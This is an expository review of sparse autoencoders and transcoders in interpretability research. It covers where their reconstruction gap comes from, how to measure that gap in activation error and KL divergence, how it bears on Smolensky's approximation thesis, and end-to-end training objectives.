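# Output-trained dictionaries, transcoders and error nodes: where the reconstruction gap in sparse dictionaries comes from

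## Sparse dictionaries and the gap they leave

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal states of a neural network. It rewrites each state, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog. These dictionaries are used mostly on language models, in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. The sum almost never equals the original state, and if researchers replace the state with the sum and let the model continue, its predictions usually get somewhat worse.

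The source of this mismatch matters in practice because an explanation in terms of a dictionary leaves out whatever the dictionary missed. The source also bears on a philosophical argument that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made in 1988, that descriptions of a neural network in terms of ordinary concepts can in general only approximate what the network does. A dictionary's nameable directions never quite add up to the network's state, which looks like evidence for his view but might equally reflect how people train dictionaries or what dictionaries can express.

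### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which carry one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The numbers at one point in the network for one token make up an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used as a standard test case, a residual-stream vector has 768 numbers.

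A single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the entries one by one does not get far. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has dimensions. In the simplest picture, an activation vector is a sum of directions, one per property, each scaled by how strongly that property is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network uses more, some of them overlap, and reading off one property picks up traces of others. (Many authors call these properties "features" as well. Here a feature is always a direction that a dictionary has learned, which may or may not match anything the network uses.)

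Overlap does little harm as long as most properties are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two properties, each present with probability p, share a single number, which is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A rule that reads positive values as the first property and negative values as the second fails only when both occur at once. If p is 1%, this happens on one input in ten thousand, and the rule recovers about 99% of the variance of each property. A linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the properties are.

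Their next example puts three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. A similar rule exactly recovers any one of the three properties when it occurs alone. But if all three occur with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with none of the properties.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that takes in an activation vector x and returns an approximation x̂ built from a few features. It works in two steps:

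z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes a score for every feature and passes the scores through a function σ that sets most of them to zero. The nonzero numbers in z are the feature activations. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector. The dictionary has far more features than the model's activation has dimensions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses 46,080 features for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

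A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a two-number activation x = (2, 3) and a dictionary of three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder score each feature by multiplying its direction with x, entry by entry, and summing. The scores are 2, 3 and 3.6. What happens next depends on σ, for which three choices are common:

- ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. With a bias of −3.2 on every score, only the third feature survives, and its activation is 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4.
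- JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 3.2, the third feature survives at its full 3.6.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. With k = 1 the third feature again survives at 3.6.

With TopK or JumpReLU, the decoder returns 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88), which is close to (2, 3). The first two features, at strengths 2 and 3, would reconstruct x exactly, so the error here comes entirely from allowing one active feature instead of two.

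Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. For a ReLU autoencoder the standard loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations, which discourages features from being active. This penalty also falls when every active feature shrinks a little, even if the same features stay active, so reconstructions tend to be too small. TopK needs no penalty because k fixes how many features can be active, and its main loss is just the squared error. JumpReLU autoencoders penalize the number of active features directly. That count has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

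The average number of features active on one token is called L0, and reconstruction quality is hard to interpret without it. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active features, approaches the number of dimensions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) treats imperfect reconstruction as inherent at the sparsity people want.

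### Measuring the gap

The reconstruction gap is what a dictionary fails to reproduce. There are two basic ways to measure it, and they may not agree.

The activation error is the vector x − x̂. In the toy case it is (−0.16, 0.12), with a squared length of 0.04, compared with 13 for x. For real dictionaries, researchers average the squared length over many tokens and normalize it. Gao and colleagues divide by the error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Researchers often report variance explained instead, which is one minus this normalized error. Shi and colleagues list a set of dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance.

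The output gap is the change in the model's predictions when x̂ replaces x and the rest of the network runs as usual. Suppose that in the toy case the later layers assign probability to only two tokens, A and B, and that the log-odds of A are ten times the activation's component along the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The true activation has a component of 0.2, which gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 88% for A. The reconstruction has a component of 0, which lowers the probability to 50%, even though the squared error is only 0.3% of the activation's squared length. If the log-odds depended only on the component along (0.6, 0.8), the same error would not change the prediction.

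Two numbers summarize an output gap. The KL divergence compares the model's probability distributions before and after the replacement. If p is the original probability of a token and q the probability after the replacement, the KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Here it is about 0.33. The cross-entropy increase compares the model's predictions with the text. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was A, the replacement raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69. If it was B, the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.69, because the damaged model puts less probability on the wrong token. Averaged over enough text, the increase is normally positive, but the KL divergence is the stricter test of whether the model still behaves as it did before.

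Braun and colleagues inserted an ordinary squared-error SAE with about 69 active features per token into the middle of GPT-2 small. The model's cross-entropy loss on their evaluation text rose by 0.145 from a baseline of 3.139.

Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. Some papers report the share of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss after deleting the activation and 100% is the loss of the original model. Deleting a whole residual-stream vector damages a model so badly that almost any dictionary scores well on this scale. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4's loss with the dictionary inserted would match that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure seems less misleading. Shi and colleagues note that some studies delete an activation by setting it to zero and others by setting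 it to its average, so their recovery percentages are not comparable.

### Smolensky's approximation thesis

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) discusses connectionism, the approach of modeling human thought with neural networks. The rival approach, which Smolensky calls the symbolic paradigm, treats thinking as applying rules to symbols that mean roughly what words mean. He describes a network at two levels. The conceptual level is described in terms of the concepts people consciously use to describe a task, and the subconceptual level in terms of the activities of individual units and the strengths of the connections between them. On his account, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. A feature in a sparse dictionary is also a pattern of this kind, because it is a direction in activation space.

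Smolensky's thesis is about what he calls the intuitive processor, the machinery behind perception, fluent speech and skilled performance generally. He holds that a "complete, formal, and precise" description of it is generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. Conceptual-level descriptions are possible, but they are incomplete (covering only some aspects of the processing), informal (for example, qualitative) or imprecise (holding only up to some approximation or idealization). In this debate, "approximate" means falling short in any of these ways, so the claim can be called the "approximation thesis". Smolensky makes an exception for a person consciously following memorized rules, where he expects a conceptual-level description to be reasonably precise.

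Smolensky argues that symbolic models relate to networks roughly as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. In one of his examples, a small network answers questions about an electric circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always reaches the right answer, and an observer could say that it obeys Ohm's law. Given contradictory information or too little time, it violates the law and satisfies as many constraints as it can. Ohm's law therefore describes the network well only within certain limits. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Stephen Stich likewise takes Smolensky to mean that exceptionless laws exist only at the subconceptual level, while conceptual generalizations hold roughly and within boundary conditions. Stich concluded that mental symbols might not exist at all, whereas Smolensky wanted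 to keep them as useful approximations.

Another of Smolensky's examples closely resembles a reconstruction gap. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that, in a sense, represents coffee. But this pattern includes elements such as brown liquid touching porcelain, which belong to coffee in a cup and not to coffee in a can. Splitting the original pattern into a "cup" part and a "coffee" part therefore leaves a remainder that comes only from the interaction of the two. In today's terms, a dictionary with one fixed direction for "cup" and one for "coffee" would have an activation error.

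He also says that the higher-level description would be exact if the network were purely linear, with each unit's activity a weighted sum of its inputs, because the laws relating concept patterns would then have the same form as the laws relating units. Useful networks are not linear, so the description is only approximate.

### From the gap to the thesis

The argument that connects dictionaries to Smolensky can be set out in four steps.

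1. The features of a sparse dictionary form a conceptual-level vocabulary, since each stands for something a person can name.
2. If a network had an exact description in such a vocabulary, a good dictionary would find it, and its reconstructions could replace the true activations at no cost.
3. The dictionaries that people have trained leave a gap, both in the activations and in the model's predictions.
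4. So the network has no exact description in such a vocabulary, and conceptual-level accounts of it are approximate.

Step 3 is a secure observation. Step 1 is plausible but less secure than it looks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls it a natural hypothesis that many of the 34 million units in one large dictionary correspond to concepts. It adds that some may correspond to whole propositions, or to properties of the system itself, and prefers the neutral word "feature". Smolensky's own examples also pose a problem, because his subconceptual elements have names. A model of English past tenses that he discusses uses phonetic elements such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Nobody consciously thinks about verbs in those terms, so he places them below the conceptual level. Many dictionary features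 may be similarly fine-grained, and a dictionary of such features with no gap would be compatible with his thesis.

Conceptual-level descriptions can also use more than a list of active features. A plain sum of word directions gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a richer scheme that binds each element (a filler, such as "cats") to a position (a role, such as subject). They multiply each filler vector with its role vector, sum the products and apply one linear map, fitting the result to the network's own vectors by squared error. When they substituted the fitted vectors for the real ones in seven language models, behavior stayed largely the same on tasks with a clear symbolic structure. Smolensky, who invented the scheme, co-wrote the paper. The result is compatible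 with his older view because the fitted vectors are still approximations, but it means that a gap left by sparse features need not carry over to every conceptual-level description.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. One difficulty is that exact reconstruction is trivial if the dictionary can be any size. Gao and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, with a separate feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and explain nothing. So step 2 has to be about dictionaries of usable size, with few active features, each of them readable. This fits Smolensky's wording, since his claim is about which descriptions are tractable, not which ones exist in principle.

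The reverse inference, that Smolensky's thesis is false if the gap closes, is weaker still. Closing the gap would remove one piece of evidence for the thesis, but a dictionary describes states, and the thesis is mainly about processing, the way one state leads to the next. Smolensky thought that analysts can usually compute the interactions between concept patterns only approximately. Even if a dictionary reconstructed every activation exactly, the rules that carry one set of features to the next might still hold only approximately.

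### Three rival sources of the gap

Step 2 assumes that a good dictionary would find an exact description if one existed. This step fails if existing dictionaries are not good in the relevant sense, which could happen in two quite different ways.

**The training objective.** Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The network may barely use a direction of large variation and depend heavily on one of small variation, as in the toy case above. Braun and colleagues argue on these grounds that standard SAEs have the wrong objective and use part of a fixed capacity on features that matter little to the model's behavior. If so, the network might have a good sparse description that the training objective does not favor. But activation error is itself measured by squared error, so a different objective should not be expected to reduce it, apart from the shrinkage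 caused by the sparsity penalty. A different objective can only move the error to places where the network is less sensitive. The objective is therefore a candidate source of the output gap.

A dictionary may leave a gap because it is too small. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error. They also found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a large dictionary stop activating, so its effective size is much smaller. A dictionary may also be too sparse, like the toy dictionary that could use only one feature where two were necessary. Or it may have the wrong form, because an SAE builds everything from straight directions. Shi and colleagues describe evidence of curved structure, such as a model's running count of characters in a line, which a dictionary can only approximate with many short straight pieces.

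Better optimization would not necessarily help with any of this. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical study, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. It finds that a real feature can remain stably in the leftover error, provided the feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are off. Hierarchies cause a different distortion. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature has to mix the labrador direction into that feature, however different the two directions are.

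Superposition is not on this list because overlap between directions does not by itself imply reconstruction error. The known lower bounds on interference concern linear attempts to recover the strength of each property. Shi and colleagues stress that these bounds do not transfer to the activation error of an SAE, whose encoder is nonlinear. In the example of the three directions at 120°, the activation is zero when all three properties are present, so a dictionary with no active features reconstructs it perfectly while missing every property.

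The remaining possibility is that the gap comes from the network itself. The network may have no exact description in a modest number of readable terms, as Smolensky's thesis requires, in which case any dictionary of this kind would leave something out. The nearest thing to evidence for this is a floor in the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the squared error of increasingly large dictionaries and got a much better fit when they let it level off above zero, which they had not expected. Their fitted equation for GPT-4 puts the floor at about 0.20 of the baseline error with 32 active features and about 0.18 with 128. Because the floor drops as more features become active, at least part of it comes from the sparsity limit and not from the network.

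They suggest that the rest could come from other kinds of structure in the activations or, at the extreme, from unstructured noise, which larger dictionaries barely capture. Noise that the network ignores would not support Smolensky's thesis, because it would increase the activation error without changing the predictions. Shi and colleagues caution that a fitted floor extrapolates from one method beyond the sizes anyone has tried. It does not prove that some error is irreducible for every method.

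More than one of these accounts could well be true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change the training objective, enlarge the dictionary, or change the target. Training the SAE to preserve the model's output is one way to change the objective. A transcoder changes the target by predicting an MLP layer's output instead of copying an activation.

| Main source of the gap | Change the objective | Enlarge the dictionary | Change the target |
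|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The output gap shrinks sharply at the same size and L0; the activation error may grow | The output gap shrinks slowly, since many new features go to directions the network hardly uses | Little gain as long as the loss is still squared error |
| Limits of the dictionary | Some gain, then a stop, since the same few features can only be better placed | Steady gain if size is the limit; a plateau if sparsity or straight directions are | The gap changes with how well sparse, straight features suit the new target |
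| The network | A remainder survives every objective | The output gap levels off above zero at any readable size and L0 | A remainder comes back at every target, and exact accounts need explicit error terms |

The first column gives the cleanest test, because changing the objective doesn't change the dictionary's size, form or sparsity. If most of the output gap then disappears, the objective caused most of it.

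It is much harder to tell whether the gap comes from the dictionary or the network. We would expect a plateau if the network had no exact description, but also if its exact description used curves, role-filler pairs, or a few more active features than the experimenter allowed. No finite series of failed dictionaries can rule out a better one that nobody has tried. The thesis can still gain support by degrees. The strongest support would come from a remainder that affects the model's predictions, persists when the dictionary's objective, size, sparsity and target are changed together, and shows no readable structure.

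## Why squared error can misjudge what the network loses

In the toy case above, the same activation error either ruined a prediction or left it unchanged, depending on what the later layers did with it. Squared error is the same in both cases because it depends only on the error's length.

### The output cost of a small error

The layers after an activation x compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probabilities p. If a small error d is added to x, each logit shifts, to a first approximation, by a weighted sum of the entries of d. The weights form a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per token and one column per dimension of the activation, so the vector of shifts is δ = J d.

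If the logits shift by δ, the KL divergence between the old probabilities and the new ones is exactly

KL = ln(Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ)) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ

For small shifts, the first term equals the average of δ under p, plus half its variance, plus terms of third and higher order. The second term subtracts the average, leaving half the variance and the higher-order terms. We would expect a variance under p because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so only differences between the shifts can matter. A shift in the logit of a very improbable token should also have little effect.

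In matrix form the variance is δᵀ F δ, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ is the Fisher information of the softmax. Substituting δ = J d gives

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ G d, with G = Jᵀ F J

G has one row and one column per dimension of the activation. For any unit vector u, uᵀ G u is the sensitivity of the output to errors along u. There is no term linear in d because the KL divergence is zero without an error and never negative. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term.

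In the toy case, the log-odds of token A were ten times the activation's component along (−0.8, 0.6), and A had a probability of 88%. The sensitivity along that direction is therefore 0.88 × 0.12 × 10², or about 10.5, and along the perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8) it is zero. For the error in that example, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.21, while the true value was 0.33. They differ because the error shifts the log-odds by 2, which is too much for the formula to be accurate. For an error a tenth as long, the formula gives 0.0021 and the true value is 0.0022.

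The formula also predicts KL divergence well in real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to activations at three depths in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the measured KL divergence with ½ dᵀ G d. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

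Squared error is dᵀ d, which is dᵀ G d with G replaced by the identity matrix. This treats every direction and every token as equally sensitive, although G changes from token to token. If the log-odds in the toy case were 6 instead of 2, the model would be almost certain of A, and dᵀ G d for the same small error would be about a fortieth as large. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call this an "objective-metric mismatch". They note that G can be zero along some directions, so that the output does not respond to small errors there. They do not measure the mismatch.

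### A budget of one feature

The mismatch matters only when the dictionary has to leave something out. If it could reproduce every activation perfectly, both measures would be zero.

Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features that vary independently. Feature A has variance 4 and sensitivity 0.001. Feature B has variance 1 and sensitivity 0.1. The dictionary can use only one of them. It reproduces that feature exactly and replaces the other with its average. The expected output error is half the missing feature's sensitivity times its variance.

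| Feature kept | Variance lost | Output cost (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 (20%) | ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 |
| B | 4 of 5 (80%) | ½ × 0.001 × 4 = 0.002 |

Training on squared error produces the dictionary that keeps A, and training on the model's output produces the one that keeps B. The second dictionary explains only 20% of the variance, which would normally count as a failure, but its output error is 25 times lower.

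Squared error ranks features by variance, whereas the output objective ranks them by variance times sensitivity. Uneven sensitivity is therefore not enough to make the two rankings differ. B has a quarter of A's variance, so it needs more than four times A's sensitivity to come out ahead. If its sensitivity were 0.003, both objectives would keep A. And if a network happens to be most sensitive along the directions in which its activations vary most, squared error will choose well without any information about the output. (In a real network, G also has entries that link different features, so two errors can partly cancel or reinforce each other in the output. The example leaves this out.)

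So the mismatch is certain as mathematics, but its practical size depends on how sensitivity and variance line up in actual models.

### Gurnee's experiment

Wes Gurnee made the first prominent measurement in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024). He ran residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 32 features per dimension, on 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. He replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and recorded the KL divergence. He then replaced each activation with a random vector that was as far from it as the reconstruction was, so both substitutions had the same squared error.

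The reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, and raised the cross-entropy loss 2 to 4 times as much.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes. Shortening the true activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, produced almost no KL divergence, and restoring the reconstruction to full length slightly increased the divergence, so the damage came from the direction of the error. The second explanation was that SAE errors at neighboring tokens might be correlated and build up, while random errors average out. To test this, he replaced the activation of a single token, at position 32, and measured the effect over the next 16 tokens in 16,000 contexts. At the replaced token and the one after it, the reconstruction still did more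 than twice the damage of a random vector at every layer, with one exception in the last layer.

The damage varied between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, he compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, and many others were far worse. Tokens that did badly at one layer tended to do badly at others, but rare tokens did no worse than common ones.

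With SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and more of the difference came from shrinkage. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because a single layer's output is a small part of the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper for a large public set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, conjectures that this is also why large errors in one attention or MLP output do little harm while small errors in the residual stream do a lot. This explains a smaller KL divergence but not obviously a smaller ratio, because scaling down the SAE error and the random error by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged as long as the quadratic formula holds.

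Gurnee thought that the squared-error objective, which is only a proxy for faithful reconstruction, "is behaving pathologically". On this view, SAEs make systematic errors, and reducing reconstruction error further may not make them more faithful to the model.

He listed other possible explanations, some of them to do with sparsity. GPT-2 small spreads its information about a token's position over about 20 dimensions, so reproducing the position alone could take 20 active features. That would be a limit of the dictionary, not a fault of the objective. Another possible explanation lay in the comparison with a random vector. Such a vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the formula gives its expected damage as half its squared length times the average sensitivity over all 768 dimensions. If the network ignores half of the dimensions and is equally sensitive to the rest, then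 on average half of the random vector's squared length has no effect. Any error of the same length confined to the dimensions in use will do twice as much damage, so we could learn nothing about SAEs from a ratio of 2.

A reader of the post suggested that the result might count in favor of SAEs. If later layers filter out small disturbances that don't align with any feature, random noise should have little effect, but a small error in a real feature's strength should get through. An SAE with the right directions and slightly wrong activations would then look worse than noise. Gurnee replied that if this were right, the reconstructions should always be among the most harmful vectors at their distance from the original activation, but many were not.

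### A fairer random direction

The worry about the comparison turned out to be justified. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with random directions that resemble the way real activations vary. Some directions were the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and others were the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. They scaled both kinds to match the length of the SAE error.

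Using two other vectors matters because moving an activation toward another one, as earlier work did, also removes part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal makes a direction considerably more disruptive, so it would have made the baseline too harsh.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap Gurnee found between reconstructions and ordinary random vectors, but most of it disappeared when they used the new baselines. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with different values of L0 had nearly the same average KL divergence as random directions with matching covariance. At other layers, the new baselines were generally closer to the SAEs than the old one was, but how close varied a good deal, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Their results are also averages over tokens, and they noted that the pattern was less clear in the individual cases they examined.

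In terms of the formula, the old baseline measures the plain average of the sensitivities. The new one measures roughly an average weighted by variance, so directions in which activations vary more count for more. In the two-feature example, the plain average is about 0.05 and the weighted average about 0.02, so matching the covariance would make random errors less harmful. But in GPT-2 small it makes them more harmful, because the network is, on average, more sensitive along the directions in which its activations vary more. Variance is therefore a reasonable first guess at which directions matter in GPT-2.

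The strong version of Gurnee's conclusion, that squared error pushes mistakes into unusually harmful directions, therefore does not seem to hold up, at least for the middle of this model. The derivation implies only that squared error doesn't measure harm, and training on it could easily leave errors about as harmful as random ones with a similar spread. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's output should beat that baseline by leaving its errors where the output is least sensitive. Matching a random baseline is a low standard, especially since SAE errors are not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) showed that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector from the activation.

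### Evidence from newer models

GPT-2 small dates from 2019, so larger and more recent models may behave differently. Newer studies do not rerun Gurnee's comparison with the improved baselines, but they test parts of the argument.

A network's output is almost certainly much more sensitive to some activation directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed activations in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions they tried were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Picozzi steered models toward a chosen change in their output, using either plain gradient steps or steps corrected by G. For the same intended change, the plain steps disturbed the rest of the output distribution roughly 11 to 127 times as much. The unevenness was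 greatest in the early and middle layers and shrank toward the output. If that holds for SAE errors as well, dictionaries in the early and middle layers could benefit most from a different objective.

It is less clear whether variance is a poor guide to sensitivity. Picozzi also switched off single features of an SAE on Pythia-410M, an open research model, in 303 trials. The effect predicted from G ranked the resulting KL divergences almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but the strength of the feature's activation alone reached 0.896. Squared error depends only on that strength if all feature directions have the same length, so its ranking for this SAE was imperfect but still informative.

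*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a less favorable result from six SAEs at one point in the small model Gemma-3 1B. The study measured how badly the effects of features, taken together, mispredict the model's behavior on three tasks, including subject–verb agreement. These errors were almost uncorrelated with the share of variance that an SAE left unexplained (correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). The errors are not the output gap itself, and six SAEs at one site is a small sample, but the result suggests that a better reconstruction score need not mean a better account of behavior.

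The most direct evidence comes from an extreme case of uneven variance. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have enormous values in a handful of dimensions. These "massive activations" give attention heads a default token to attend to. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that they concentrated 70% to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance in one direction in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

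In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. The SAEs left 33% of this remainder unexplained, but because the remainder is so small, they still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan then subtracted this one direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest with the same squared-error objective, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. Both versions of the SAE used 64 active features per token.

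| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Added loss, standard SAE | Added loss, direction handled separately | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The extra number that carries the dominant direction explains little of the gain on Qwen. With 63 features plus that number, the SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstructing the rest of the activation. The standard SAE seems to have used too many of its features on the dominant direction. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of its 64 active features pointed at least slightly along that direction, and on ordinary Qwen tokens about 27 did. That direction has so much variance that even a tiny relative error in it produces a large squared error,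 so training keeps assigning features to it.

This is close to the two-feature example, except that the network does use the dominant direction, which is why it had to be put back. But the direction's importance is not proportional to its variance. The results on Qwen show that the weighting built into squared error can account for a large part of an output gap, though more than half of the added loss remained. The results on the other models show that this distortion usually accounts for much less.

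The finding may also affect one of Lee and Heimersheim's baselines. If its covariance included the tokens with massive activations, most of its random directions would have pointed nearly the same way. Their other baseline, which uses random pairs of real activations, is much less exposed to this problem. Massive activations occurred on only 1.4% of GPT-2 tokens in Delisle and Tan's data, so about 97% of such pairs would contain none. The two baselines gave nearly the same results, so the dominant direction is unlikely to explain why Gurnee's excess disappeared.

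### When the errors are not small

Everything derived from G assumes small errors, but actual SAE errors are often not small. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled an ordinary SAE's error to different lengths, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, whereas a quadratic curve would have kept getting steeper.

The later study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim shows another departure from the quadratic picture. A quadratic formula can't single out more directions than the activation has dimensions, yet under superposition the network has more features than that. They tested whether networks nevertheless respond differently to single features than to mixtures, by disturbing an activation along each of two candidate features and along mixtures of the two. Some candidates were average differences in activations between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran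 home", and others were feature directions from an SAE. They then fitted an exponent to the size of the disturbance needed to produce a strong response. An exponent of 2 fits the quadratic picture, and a higher one means that mixtures have less effect than single features.

The median exponent was 2.30 for the paired-prompt directions, 2.19 for the SAE features and 2.02 for differences between unrelated activations. This supports the suggestion under Gurnee's post that networks respond more to errors along features than to generic ones. But the effect is small for a mixture of two features. With an exponent of 2.3, and with the sensitivities of the two features put on a common scale, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure feature to have the same effect. Mixtures of many features could differ more.

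So replacing the identity with G would correct squared error only when the reconstruction error is small. Training directly on the KL divergence avoids the approximation because it uses the whole change in the output, whatever the size of the error. But it does not guarantee features that affect the output more strongly. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along single features of SAEs trained this way, the predictions changed no more than they did with ordinary SAE features.

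## Autoencoders trained on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary SAE and differs only in its training loss, which depends on how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small and compared them with ordinary SAEs of the same size. Little besides the loss differs between the two kinds, so this comparison is close to the clean test of the training objective described earlier.

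### Three losses

One training step works as follows.

1. Run the original model on a text and keep its predicted distribution p for each next token.
2. Take the activation x at the chosen layer and compute the SAE's reconstruction x̂.
3. Put x̂ in the place of x and run the remaining layers, which gives a second distribution q.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions, add the sparsity penalty, and pass the gradient back through the later layers to the SAE. Only the SAE's weights change.

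The model's weights have to stay frozen. Otherwise the model could adapt to the dictionary, and a small KL divergence would be weak evidence about the original network.

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. Here x_k is the original activation at layer k, and x̂_k is the activation at the same layer when the SAE is inserted at layer l. L is the number of layers in the model, and z denotes the feature activations.

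L_local = ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + φ‖z‖₁

L_e2e = KL(q, p) + φ‖z‖₁

L_e2e+ds = KL(q, p) + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σ ‖x_k − x̂_k‖², summed over k from l + 1 to L − 1

L_local is the standard loss, and an SAE trained on it is a local SAE. L_e2e gives the pure end-to-end SAE. L_e2e+ds adds the squared error at every layer after the SAE, and the result can be called the downstream SAE. The constant φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and β the weight of the later-layer errors. (Braun and colleagues write q first, the reverse of the order used earlier, but for small errors the order hardly matters.)

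The loss includes downstream terms because a reconstruction can produce the right prediction through the wrong activations. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, that the next layer copies both, and that the log-odds of token A are the first number plus twice the second. On ordinary text, the second number is always zero. For the activation (2, 0), the log-odds are 2. A feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 reconstructs this activation exactly, but a feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 1 also gives log-odds of 2. Both reconstructions have a KL divergence of zero, so without the downstream terms the wrong one would have the lower loss, because its sparsity penalty is 1 instead of 2. The downstream terms penalize the wrong reconstruction because it makes the next layer contain (0, 1) instead of (2, 0), a squared error of 5.

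The loss L_e2e+ds has no squared-error term at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can discard information that later layers don't use. But its downstream terms penalize squared error at later layers, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead the SAE to learn features with little effect on the output.

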